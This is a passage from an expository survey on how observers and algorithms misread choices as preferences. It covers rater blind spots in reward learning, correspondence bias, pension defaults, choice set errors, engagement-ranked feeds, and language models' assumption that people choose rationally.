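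If the rater notices the flaw in another piece and scores that piece −9, the flaw must be worth −10. The program can then revise the score of the first piece from 1 to −9, even though the rater still thinks it is fine. Lang and Forré's general condition is that the features raters perceive across all the outputs they score must vary enough to account for the features of every possible output. Known facts about people's preferences can fill some gaps. In one of their examples, three stories are enough to learn a child's taste for four features because children who like scary stories are assumed to dislike moral lessons equally strongly.

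The method requires the program to represent both the flaw and the rater's failure to notice it. Since no one has a full list of what people care about or notice, Lang and Forré looked for a weaker requirement. They proved that the program can use a different model of the rater if that model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. A broader model is more likely to include the truth, but it has at least as much ambiguity as the true model.

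They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models. These representations may contain the concepts people use in a form that a linear conversion could recover. This is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper, and they leave experiments to future work.

### When the learner can't see what happened

The program may have incomplete information too. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) consider a program that sees only what a person types or clicks, and has to use a model learned from data to infer hidden facts such as the person's goals and beliefs. Each inference builds on the last, so errors in the model could accumulate over a conversation.

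They proved a limit on this accumulation for one family of models. After t steps, the average error in the program's beliefs is at most:

c × (1 − α^t) / (1 − α)

Here c reflects how inaccurate the learned model is, and α measures how far old errors carry over into later beliefs. However long the conversation, the limit never exceeds 2c if α is 0.5, but it can approach 10c if α is 0.9. The result requires α to be below 1, so in practice the hidden situation must change in a way that soon makes its earlier state irrelevant. A lasting goal or a stubborn false belief may not meet this condition.

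Zolnouri and Cayci then divided the limit on the error in the learned reward into three parts. The first comes from having too few comparisons and shrinks as people make more of them. The second comes from the program's inaccurate beliefs about the hidden situation, and more comparisons don't remove it. The third comes from an adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the data are uninformative.

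These limits apply when the learned model is slightly inaccurate but some setting of its parameters would be exactly correct. They don't cover a misspecified model, such as one that assumes people always know the opening hours.

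## A constrained or default choice read as a free one

If a coach assigns a student to defend Fidel Castro in a debate, the speech reveals little about the student's opinion, even if the student knows all the facts about Cuba and says exactly what they planned to say. An observer who overlooks the assignment will think the student believes what they said. Similar mistakes arise when people keep a default or pick the only option they noticed.

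### Essays on an assigned side

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students a short essay about Castro's Cuba, supposedly written by another student in an exam. The essay either defended or criticised Castro, and the exam question either assigned the writer a side or left the choice open. Readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). The readers' own attitudes averaged 32.

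| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Teacher assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

Readers who knew that the teacher had assigned the side still used the essay to judge the writer's own view, but they gave it about half as much weight. They disagreed most about writers who had to defend Castro. Some readers took the essay as sincere, while others dismissed it almost entirely.

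Some readers may have missed or doubted the instruction, so Jones and Harris ran a second experiment with 97 students, in which a debating team's adviser assigned the sides. The average ratings for assigned speeches were again far apart, at 41.3 and 23.7. Yet readers of the assigned speeches for Castro knew that the debater had little freedom, rating it at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Having some readers first write a speech on an assigned side made no consistent difference.

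Readers did compare what debaters said with what the adviser had told them to say. When a debater gave a balanced speech, readers rated the debater's attitude toward Castro at 33 if the debater had been told to defend him and at about 40 if told to attack him. Jones and Harris concluded that people take constraints into account, but perhaps less than they should.

### Why people infer attitudes from constrained behaviour

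This is correspondence bias, the tendency to infer traits or attitudes from behaviour that the situation can explain. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, argue that it has four separate causes:

- Observers may not see the constraint. In a mock quiz show, experimenters arbitrarily chose some people to write questions about obscure things they happened to know, and others to answer. Observers thought the question writers were brighter. Callers who blame a slow phone line on the other person make the same mistake.
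- Observers may underestimate the constraint. When a researcher asked students whether they would agree to write an essay against their own views, nearly three quarters said they would not. In practice, most people comply with such requests.
- Knowing about the situation can change how the behaviour looks. People watched a silent film of a woman in an interview. Those who learned afterwards that the topic was sex made allowances for it, and judged her a less anxious person than those who learned that it was politics. Among people who knew the topic beforehand, the result was the reverse, apparently because they expected a woman talking about sex to look anxious and saw more anxiety in her behaviour.
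- Observers may jump to a conclusion about the person and fail to correct it. In another study, observers watched a nervous woman while subtitles showed what she was discussing. Observers who had to memorise the topics were the least likely to make allowances for them.

Gilbert and Malone also distinguish between constraints that remove options and constraints that change an option's consequences. A quiz contestant who doesn't know an answer can't give it. A debater could attack Castro against the coach's instructions, but would lose the coach's goodwill. In a behavioural model, the first kind of constraint changes the choice set (the options the person had), and the second changes how rewarding each option is.

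These experiments don't show how often people underestimate how much a situation affects behavior in ordinary life, because psychologists deliberately study situations where people are likely to do so. People also sometimes overestimate a situation's influence. In one study, they gave a worker too little credit for honesty because a supervisor had been watching, although the worker would have been honest anyway.

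### How much an assigned essay should reveal

Gilbert and Malone consider it an error to infer a writer's attitude from an assigned essay. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, reply that situations rarely determine behaviour completely. Some students refuse to write what a teacher assigns, so a student who complies is a little more likely than average to agree with the essay.

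A hypothetical example shows how much more likely this is. Suppose 30 per cent of students favour Castro, and all of them would write an essay defending him if asked. The other 70 per cent oppose him, and only some of them would agree to write it. The table shows what a reader should conclude about a student who wrote the essay.

| Opponents who would comply | Probability that the writer favours Castro |
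|---|---|
| 27% | 61% |
| 67% | 39% |
| 85% | 34% |
| 100% | 30% |

The essay is no evidence of the writer's views only if everyone who opposes its position would agree to write it. About 27 per cent of students predicted that they would write an essay against their own views, and about 67 per cent actually complied in the same research. Walker and colleagues also cite a 1995 repeat of the Castro experiment in which participants expected 85 per cent to comply. If the true rate is 67 per cent, a reader who expects 27 per cent will infer far too much from the essay, and one who expects 85 per cent will infer slightly too little.

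Walker and colleagues' own model allows situations and attitudes to vary in strength:

log(P(act) / (1 − P(act))) = s + d

Here s is how strongly the situation encourages the act, and d is how strongly the person is inclined towards it. A museum visitor with d = 1 donates 73 per cent of the time when nobody is watching. If an attendant beside the donation jar raises this to 92 per cent, then s is about 1.5.

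An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer a visitor's generosity from a donation. Suppose generosity has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among visitors. If there is no pressure either way, a donation raises the estimate to about 0.4. If the jar is missing (s = −3) and the visitor donates anyway, the estimate rises to about 0.8. If the attendant has just pleaded for help to keep the museum open (s = 3), the estimate rises by less than 0.1, because nearly everyone would donate.

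In this paper, Walker and colleagues applied the model to earlier experiments and ran no new ones. For the Castro essays, they assumed that 88 per cent of neutral students would write on the assigned side if instructed to. The model gives an assigned essay less weight than a freely chosen one, but still some weight, as the readers did. It gives the assigned essay almost no weight only if more than 98 per cent would comply.

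The model also explains a result that is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to overrate attitudes. In a 1982 experiment, readers of an essay on legalising marijuana knew the writer's opinion and judged whether the researchers had pressured the writer. They inferred some pressure even when the writer already agreed with the essay. According to the model, this is reasonable because people don't always express the opinions they hold, so pressure may still help explain why the writer did.

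When someone had to write in favour of legalisation and did so half-heartedly, readers concluded that the writer was against it. The model makes the same inference, because a neutral person under that pressure would have written something stronger. People often read a lukewarm job reference the same way.

Walker and colleagues chose the model's numbers instead of measuring what readers believed about the instructions, so the match shows only that readers could have been reasoning correctly. They acknowledge that readers could have given the same ratings if they wrongly believed that instructions compel everyone and then failed to draw the right conclusion from that belief. They prefer their explanation because it is simpler.

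In the "Bucket-Toss" study, Walker and Vul (2021, *Blame the Player and the Game*) measured these beliefs separately. They asked one group how many people could throw a coin into various containers, such as a shot glass or a paddling pool. Another group saw a player succeed or miss and judged the player's skill. Their judgements were close to what the model predicts from the first group's estimates. Walker and Vul also varied either the player's skill or the task's difficulty and measured how much participants attributed to the other, unobserved cause. These attributions changed gradually, in roughly the same way for skill as for difficulty, which counts against a general preference for explanations about the person. But a coin toss involves no social pressure, and the difficulty estimates were people's guesses, not counts of successful throws.

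A reader can also reason consistently from mistaken beliefs and reach a wrong conclusion. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, cites studies in which readers estimated writers' attitudes from essays that other participants had actually written on an assigned side. The estimates were closer to the position in the essay than to the attitudes the writers reported. Jennings collected judgements from 127 students and found a model of consistent reasoning that closely matched their average judgements. The fit depended on choosing a suitable value for the strength of the instruction, so it doesn't show that the students had judged that strength correctly.

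Observers would therefore still be biased if they systematically underestimated how many people comply, even if they reasoned soundly from that estimate. They would be biased too if they drew a stronger conclusion than their own estimate supports. The distraction experiments are also difficult to explain as correct reasoning, because observers who were busy memorising the topics had the same information about the nervous woman as everyone else but reached a different conclusion. Walker and colleagues leave those experiments out of their analysis.

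### Employees who keep the default

People who are free to choose may never make an active choice. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American employer that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, while leaving them free to opt out. According to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, participation among new employees more than doubled, so fewer than half must have taken part when they had to sign up themselves.

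The share of employees who take part in a workplace pension doesn't show how many want to save. Suppose that 40 per cent join when they have to sign up, and 85 per cent stay in when the employer enrols them. Suppose also that the two groups of employees are alike, and that nobody who would sign up would opt out. Then 40 per cent take part under either system, 15 per cent stay out under either, and 45 per cent do whatever requires no action. An observer might conclude from the first figure alone that most employees don't want a pension, or from the second alone that nearly all do. Even with both figures, the observer can't tell what the 45 per cent want.

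The default also affected how much employees saved and where they invested. Madrian and Shea found that many kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. Many also contributed too little to receive their employer's full matching payment, according to Chicago Booth. An observer who assumed that these employees had compared all the options would have to conclude that they didn't want the extra money.

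Madrian and Shea attribute this behaviour partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. An employee who never looked at the form has revealed almost nothing about their preferences, while one who took the default as advice probably wanted a good investment but may have been wrong about which one that was.

### When the program adds an option the person never had

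A program that learns from choices also has to assume which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when this assumption is wrong. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its bright packaging stands out, and never notices a cheaper pack that contains more. A program that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

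The error comes from the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over every option in the choice set. If the set contains only one option, the probability of choosing it is 1 whatever the person wants, so the choice gives no information about their preferences. An employee who never looked at the pension form is in this position. If the program includes options the person never considered, it treats them as rejected.

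Suppose a shopper sees a £3 pack and a £4 pack, misses a £1 pack on the bottom shelf, and buys the £3 one. The program gives equal prior probability to two types of shopper. A saver values a pack at minus its price in pounds, and a spender, who takes a high price as a sign of quality, values it at plus its price. With β = 1, a saver choosing between the two packs the shopper saw would buy the £3 one 73 per cent of the time, and a spender 27 per cent, so the shopper is probably a saver.

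| Packs in the assumed choice set | Probability that the shopper is a saver |
|---|---|
| £3, £4 (what the shopper saw) | 73% |
| £1, £3, £4 | 31% |
| £1, £3 | 12% |
| £1, £3, £4, £6 | 73% |

Adding the £1 pack reverses the conclusion, because a saver who had seen it would probably have bought it. If the shopper buys the £3 pack on five visits without noticing the £1 pack, the program calculates a 98 per cent probability that the shopper is a spender.

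If the program also leaves out the £4 pack, the error gets worse. The £3 pack is then the most expensive in the assumed set, so buying it looks like an attempt to spend as much as possible. Adding a £6 pack has the opposite effect, because the shopper appears to have turned down a pack that a spender would have wanted. The estimate happens to return to 73 per cent, although the program is still wrong about what the shopper saw.

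### Which errors do most harm

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulations of a robot crossing a grid with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and the robot inferred from that route how much the person disliked lava and long routes. The researchers compared how well the robot performed when it assumed the wrong set and when it assumed the right one.

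They grouped the errors by how the two sets differed and by whether the person could have demonstrated the best route in either set. The table gives the average loss in true reward over 24 cases for each kind of error. A negative number means the robot happened to do better with the wrong set.

| Could the person demonstrate the best route? | Error in the robot's assumed set | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
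| Yes | Leaves out routes the person had | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds routes the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds routes the person lacked | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes didn't matter much. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a loss of 24.7. In these, the demonstrated route can be the worst one in the robot's assumed set, just as the £3 pack was the most expensive once the £4 one was missing. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long routes. If the assumed set contains every route the person had, it usually includes a route worse than the one they chose, which limits the loss.

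When the person could demonstrate the best route, the robot tended to be too confident if its model left out some of the person's other options, and less confident than it should have been if its model added options. Freedman and colleagues proved that these errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options and each set is equally likely to be the one they really had. For every harmful mistake, there is then an equally likely mistake in the other direction that helps by the same amount.

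People's real blind spots are unlikely to be so evenly balanced. In a further simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at a square marked as the goal, while the robot assumed they had also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The person therefore demonstrated a long route through lava, which badly misled the robot and resulted in a loss of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming a large choice set, because the program is then less likely to leave out worse options that a person really did turn down. But they drew most of the choice sets in their simulations at random, whereas shoppers are more likely to overlook packs that are plain or on a low shelf. If the overlooked options are mostly cheap, including them all will consistently bias the program towards concluding that shoppers like to spend.

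### Seeing both options but missing the difference

A person can also look at two options and miss what makes one better. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this problem in RLHF, where people compare answers from a language model. A rater may read both answers but fail to notice that the more fluent one is subtly misleading. The model does not cover options missing from the choice set, but it does include a term for defaults:

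log(P(first) / P(second)) = η + β × (V(first) − V(second))

Here β measures how much attention raters pay to the difference, which can vary between comparisons, and η represents any tendency to choose one answer regardless of its value, such as because of its position or familiar format. If raters split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few raters notice. A standard program treats them as equally good.

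Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 52 per cent of the time and A over C equally often, but they choose B over C 62 per cent of the time because that difference is easier to see. Given equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a standard program scores A at 0.27, B at 0.33 and C at 0. It ranks B first because B beats C by a wide margin.

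Xing proved that a program can't separate values, attention and defaults using choices alone. For any set of values, some combination of attention and defaults will explain the same choices, so more comparisons of the same kind won't identify the right values. Likewise, high participation in the pension plan doesn't show that employees want to save, because a strong enough default could produce it either way.

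Real votes show some evidence of this kind of distortion. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. If a single score for each model determined its chances, the results would be inconsistent with those scores only through random variation. By Xing's measure, the inconsistent part was 4.2 per cent, compared with about 2.5 per cent expected by chance. Uneven attention could explain the excess, but so could combining votes from people with different tastes who asked different questions.

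Records of where people look could help show what they noticed. In another dataset Xing analysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. When they looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, their odds of choosing it were about two and a half times as high, after allowing for the real difference between the bars. But people may also look longer at an option because they are already inclined to choose it.

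## A click read as approval

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products someone sees, also treat attention as a sign of preference. They record what people click on, how long they watch and what they reply to, and use this to decide what to show next. The inference goes wrong when people click on things they would rather not see.

### How a feed scores a post

Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the actions a user is likely to take. A program trained on past behaviour estimates the probability of each action, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that platforms often add hundreds of further terms to this sum.

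In 2023, Twitter published the weights its algorithm gave to likes, retweets and replies. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet. Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's wedding photo, a 1 per cent chance of retweeting it and a 1 per cent chance of replying. Suppose the same user has a 4 per cent chance of liking an infuriating political post, a 2 per cent chance of retweeting it and a 5 per cent chance of replying.

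wedding photo = 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.01 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.38

political post = 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.02 + 27 × 0.05 = 1.39

The political post ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. Twitter's formula also gave a high weight to predicted complaints such as "not interested in this tweet", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*. A user who complained about such posts could therefore push them down. Twitter, now called X, still ranked posts by a weighted combination of predicted engagements in 2026, according to *X algorithm*, xAI's description of its code.

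The behavioural model here is revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that a platform makes a mistake when it predicts clicks but hopes to learn what people like. Predicting engagement is not a mistake if the platform only wants engagement.

### A user with an impulsive side

A party guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, and the host refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may wish the host would take the bowl away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem for online platforms. The modelled platform tries to benefit its users, so any harm comes from misunderstanding them rather than from a wish to sell advertising.

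The user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and sees one item after another. Four quantities matter:

- Value (v) is what an item is worth on average to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- The outside option (W) is what the user could gain by spending the same time on something else.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side is still interested.
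- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item makes the impulsive side go straight on to the next one.

Once the reflective side has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to it, and each one costs W. The user leaves as soon as an item fails to hook the impulsive side. On average:

items per session = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers the rest. The reflective side foresees this and decides whether to visit, so the user stays away if the net benefit would be negative.

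Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The user wants to see 10 items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish without changing its value.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions nearly double in length while the user loses almost all of the benefit. At a moreishness of about 0.91 the benefit reaches zero, and above that the user quits. A company that takes long sessions as a sign of satisfaction would not expect the users with the longest sessions to delete their accounts.

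Session length alone can't reveal the problem. If the platform had found content that held the reflective side's interest for 19 items, sessions would have been just as long, but the user would have gained 19 instead of 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, either it is more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer but is worth less per item. The second can happen even if the user has no impulsive side. A single clear repair video might have a value of 5 and a span of 0.5, which gives 2 items and a benefit of 8. A rambling series with a value of 1.5 and a span of 0.9 gives 10 items and a benefit of 5.

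More use can also mean more benefit. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising engagement is close to the best a platform can do. Moreishness and value often rise together, because gripping videos tend to be more enjoyable. Suppose value in the example rises from 2 towards 3 as moreishness rises from 0 towards 1. The user's benefit then grows from 10 to nearly 15 as moreishness reaches 0.68, but falls to zero by 0.95, where sessions are longest. Making a feed steadily more moreish could therefore help users at first and harm them later.

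In the model, the user's real preferences are those of the reflective side. The model doesn't depend on why the two sides differ. One possible reason is that people give the present too much weight, as gym members may do.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users through a crowdworking site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it and how it made them feel.

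The table shows how the tweets Twitter chose differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Users wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Users wanted to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |

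Judged by what users said they wanted, Twitter's ranking did slightly better than showing the newest tweets first, but modestly worse for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, time spent and stated wishes conflicted.

The researchers also built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as in Twitter's timeline. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter, so they may have had few civil tweets from opponents to include. Their participants were also younger and more often Democrats than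 Twitter users in general.

The gap is larger for news feeds. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared feeds that young adults had arranged for themselves with a feed ranked for maximum engagement. The engagement feed was less similar to the young adults' own feeds than to a random feed. If engagement were unrelated to what these people wanted, it would have been about equally similar to both, so high engagement was a sign that people would rank a news post lower.

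### Ranking by surveys and return visits

A platform can try to correct for this by ranking posts on what users say about them or on whether users come back. Both approaches need long tests. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, watch time had fallen by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but was higher than a comparison group's after three months. At Facebook, users whose feeds had fewer filters for clickbait and other poor content were more active after a month but less active after two years.

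Meta has published some of the largest recent tests of surveys. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's previous rules marked a video as a match, they were right only 48.3 per cent of the time. A model trained on the survey answers was right 63.2 per cent of the time. In a test with over 10 million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking produced 5.4 per cent more high ratings, 6.8 per cent fewer low ones and 5.2 per cent more engagement. Return visits also rose, which is more informative than the better ratings because the model was trained on the same question that users were rating. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports similar gains in satisfaction, retention and watch time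 from a one-week test on another short-video platform.

The wording of the question matters. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked people after a video how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Adding the answers to a model based on past behaviour raised its accuracy at predicting next-day return from 78 to 83 per cent. Adding answers about whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests made no significant difference. So what people consider worthwhile may differ partly from what brings them back. When the researchers used the new question in ranking for 14 days, "not interested" reports fell by 2.6 per cent, but sessions per user rose by only 0.03 per cent. The researchers say these results do not establish any longer-term benefit.

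Pinterest, a site where people save images, has tested ranking by later behaviour. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent in a two-month experiment with about 12 million users in each group. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looks at which actions came before occasional users became regular ones. Clicks seemed to be a good sign, but became a bad one once the researchers allowed for how many images each person had seen. Saving an image remained a good sign.

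Return visits are better evidence than clicks if the reflective side decides when to visit, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume. But in their model the user with 19-item sessions keeps coming back for a benefit of 1, so returning shows only that the benefit is above zero. The number of people who return is more informative. Someone with slightly better things to do (W = 1.2) would gain 8 when moreishness is 0, but would lose 2.8 at 0.9 and so would leave. A platform that saw longer sessions from fewer people would have reason to worry. But this signal could also mislead if habit brings people back.

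A platform can also rank by someone else's idea of a good feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on three platforms for six months, testing five rankings that favoured content such as constructive posts or reliable news. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Hostility between supporters of different parties fell slightly. Participants' well-being didn't change measurably, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The rise on X suggests that its engagement ranking was not even maximising use, and the worse experiences suggest that people may not enjoy what researchers consider good for them.

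### How a wrong guess produces its own evidence

Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and keeps the habit in check by buying only small bags. The pantry records that the owner finishes every bag, so it orders larger bags and then more of them. The owner eats more because there is more to eat, which seems to confirm the pantry's choice. The owner had bought small bags to act on a considered preference, but the pantry now decides how much to buy.

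A feed can create the same kind of loop even for someone with no impulsive side. Suppose a person clicks on 10 per cent of gossip posts and 10 per cent of science posts. The program starts with the wrong estimate that they prefer gossip, and shows 60 gossip posts and 40 science posts. On average, the person clicks on 6 gossip posts and 4 science posts, which seem to support the estimate. If the program then sets each topic's share in proportion to the square of its clicks, to favour whatever seems popular, gossip's expected share rises to 69 per cent, then 84, then 96, even though the person's interests haven't changed.

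Dividing clicks by the number of posts shown would fix this, because both topics would score 10 per cent. But a program that always shows the topic with the higher score can still get stuck on one topic. If it tries 20 posts on each topic, there is a 12 per cent chance that the person clicks on none of the science posts. Unless the same happens with gossip, the program will stop showing science and never collect the clicks that would correct the science score.

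Showing some posts at random would solve that problem but not the pantry's. The pantry correctly counts how much its owner eats. Its error is the assumption that people want whatever they eat, and more varied data can't correct that unless they include something other than eating.

On real platforms, the loop also affects the baseline researchers use to measure it. Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so even a list of the newest tweets partly reflects earlier rankings. Writers may also learn to produce what the ranking rewards. Comparing the two timelines could therefore miss some of the ranking's influence.

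It is unclear how strong these loops are in practice. Many people suspected that YouTube's recommendations were drawing viewers towards extreme videos, but Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which viewers often reached those videos through subscriptions and links from other sites. Some of what looks like the result of a loop may be what people were already looking for.

### The case for clicks

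Engagement does contain information about what people want. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over the next three months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This could be because ranked feeds are useful, since they save people the tedium of sorting through hundreds of posts to find the interesting ones. But the result would be the same if ranked feeds were just harder to stop scrolling. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media didn't become less happy, and some became happier.

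Clicks are also plentiful and easy to collect, whereas few people answer surveys. A platform that wants to rank every post by stated preference therefore has to predict most of the answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2. These predictions often rely on engagement too. Meta's survey model, for example, takes as inputs the main ranking system's predictions of what people will do.

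What people say can also mislead, because they may give the answer that sounds good. The young adults who arranged their own news feeds said they wanted to see diverse political views, yet their feeds contained about as much from the other side as the engagement feed did. They may have exaggerated their interest in other views, or liked the idea but not the particular posts available.

Comparing behaviour in different settings can sometimes help settle such questions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a study of Facebook in which the main feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower, even though users said they valued them as much as posts from friends of their own race. Users may have said so only because it sounded better, but two results suggest that hasty clicking was at least partly responsible. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, did not show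 the same bias, and time pressure made people's choices more biased in a laboratory experiment. Politics seems different, since Milli and colleagues found that people also favoured their own side when they said what they wanted to see.

People would stand by some of their impulsive choices. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that automatic responses usually serve people well, and can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations. Someone who laughs at a silly video and watches another may be glad they did, even if they would never have listed silly videos in a survey. An observer that treats every impulsive choice as a lapse would also misread people.

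People also differ in which impulses they regret. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, note that respecting people's choices does little to correct their mistakes, while steering everyone towards the same behaviour downplays their differences. A feed that demoted celebrity gossip for everyone would help readers who regret the time they spend on it, but those who look forward to it would see less of it.

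## An unreasoned choice read as a reasoned one by a language model

A language model picks up its behavioural model during training, without anyone writing it down. A feed's designers, by contrast, decide how much a click or a reply counts, and Twitter could publish its weights. The language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, including novels, advice columns and arguments about why someone did something, and developers then adjust it with RLHF. Its answers depend on the resulting behavioural model whenever a user asks what a friend's silence means, or wants a flight but doesn't say what matters to them.

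Researchers have to work out this behavioural model from the language model's answers. They can ask the language model to predict what people will choose, or show it a choice and ask what the person wanted.

### Predicting which bet people will take

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, did both. For the predictions, they used 9,831 problems from a collection of real choices between two gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem. They compared the models' predictions with what people chose, and with the choices of someone who always takes the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability). The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

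| | With people's choices | With the highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher expected value, but people often choose otherwise. In a check on 1,000 problems, the models also gave the same prediction every time the researchers repeated a question, as if everyone would make the same choice.

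Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's predictions were less like those of a rational chooser (0.41) but no closer to people's choices (0.60). They looked like a mixture of weighing the probabilities correctly and ignoring them. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to human choices than its predictions for humans were.

Expected value is a narrow standard of rationality, since someone who takes a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 may be cautious rather than irrational. But the models were asked to predict what people would do, and a model that doesn't account for caution will still predict such choices incorrectly.

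### Why the models' inferences still resemble people's

For the second task, Liu and colleagues reused the 47 choices between bags of sweets that Jern and colleagues had given to students. The models compared the choices two at a time and picked the one that more strongly suggested a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the students' ranking, and at 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets.

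The models predicted people's choices poorly but interpreted choices much as people do. Both can be true because people don't choose the way they expect others to. People often act on impulse or a rough guess, but they tend to assume that someone else's choice was made for a good reason. The language models seem to have learned that assumption.

An example shows how one assumption can produce both results. Suppose 20 of a shop's 100 customers worry about breaking their new phone, and 90 per cent of them buy insurance. The other 80 aren't worried, but 30 per cent of them buy it anyway because the cashier asks and they say yes without thinking. An observer who assumes that people think such purchases through expects only 2 per cent of the unworried customers to buy. The observer therefore predicts about 20 sales when there are 42, and is 92 per cent sure that a buyer is worried when the true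 figure is 43 per cent. A second person who makes the same assumption will find the inference sensible, so their agreement isn't evidence that it is right.

The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.97, since the sweets task didn't record what the choosers actually liked. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask people to predict the gambles, but they cite an earlier study that fits their explanation, in which people expected others to be less swayed by risk than they were themselves.

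Liu and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could teach a model this assumption. Editors remove mistakes and faulty logic from much of the text models learn from. People who rate a model's answers may also reward what they expect a sensible person to say, which isn't always what a person would do.

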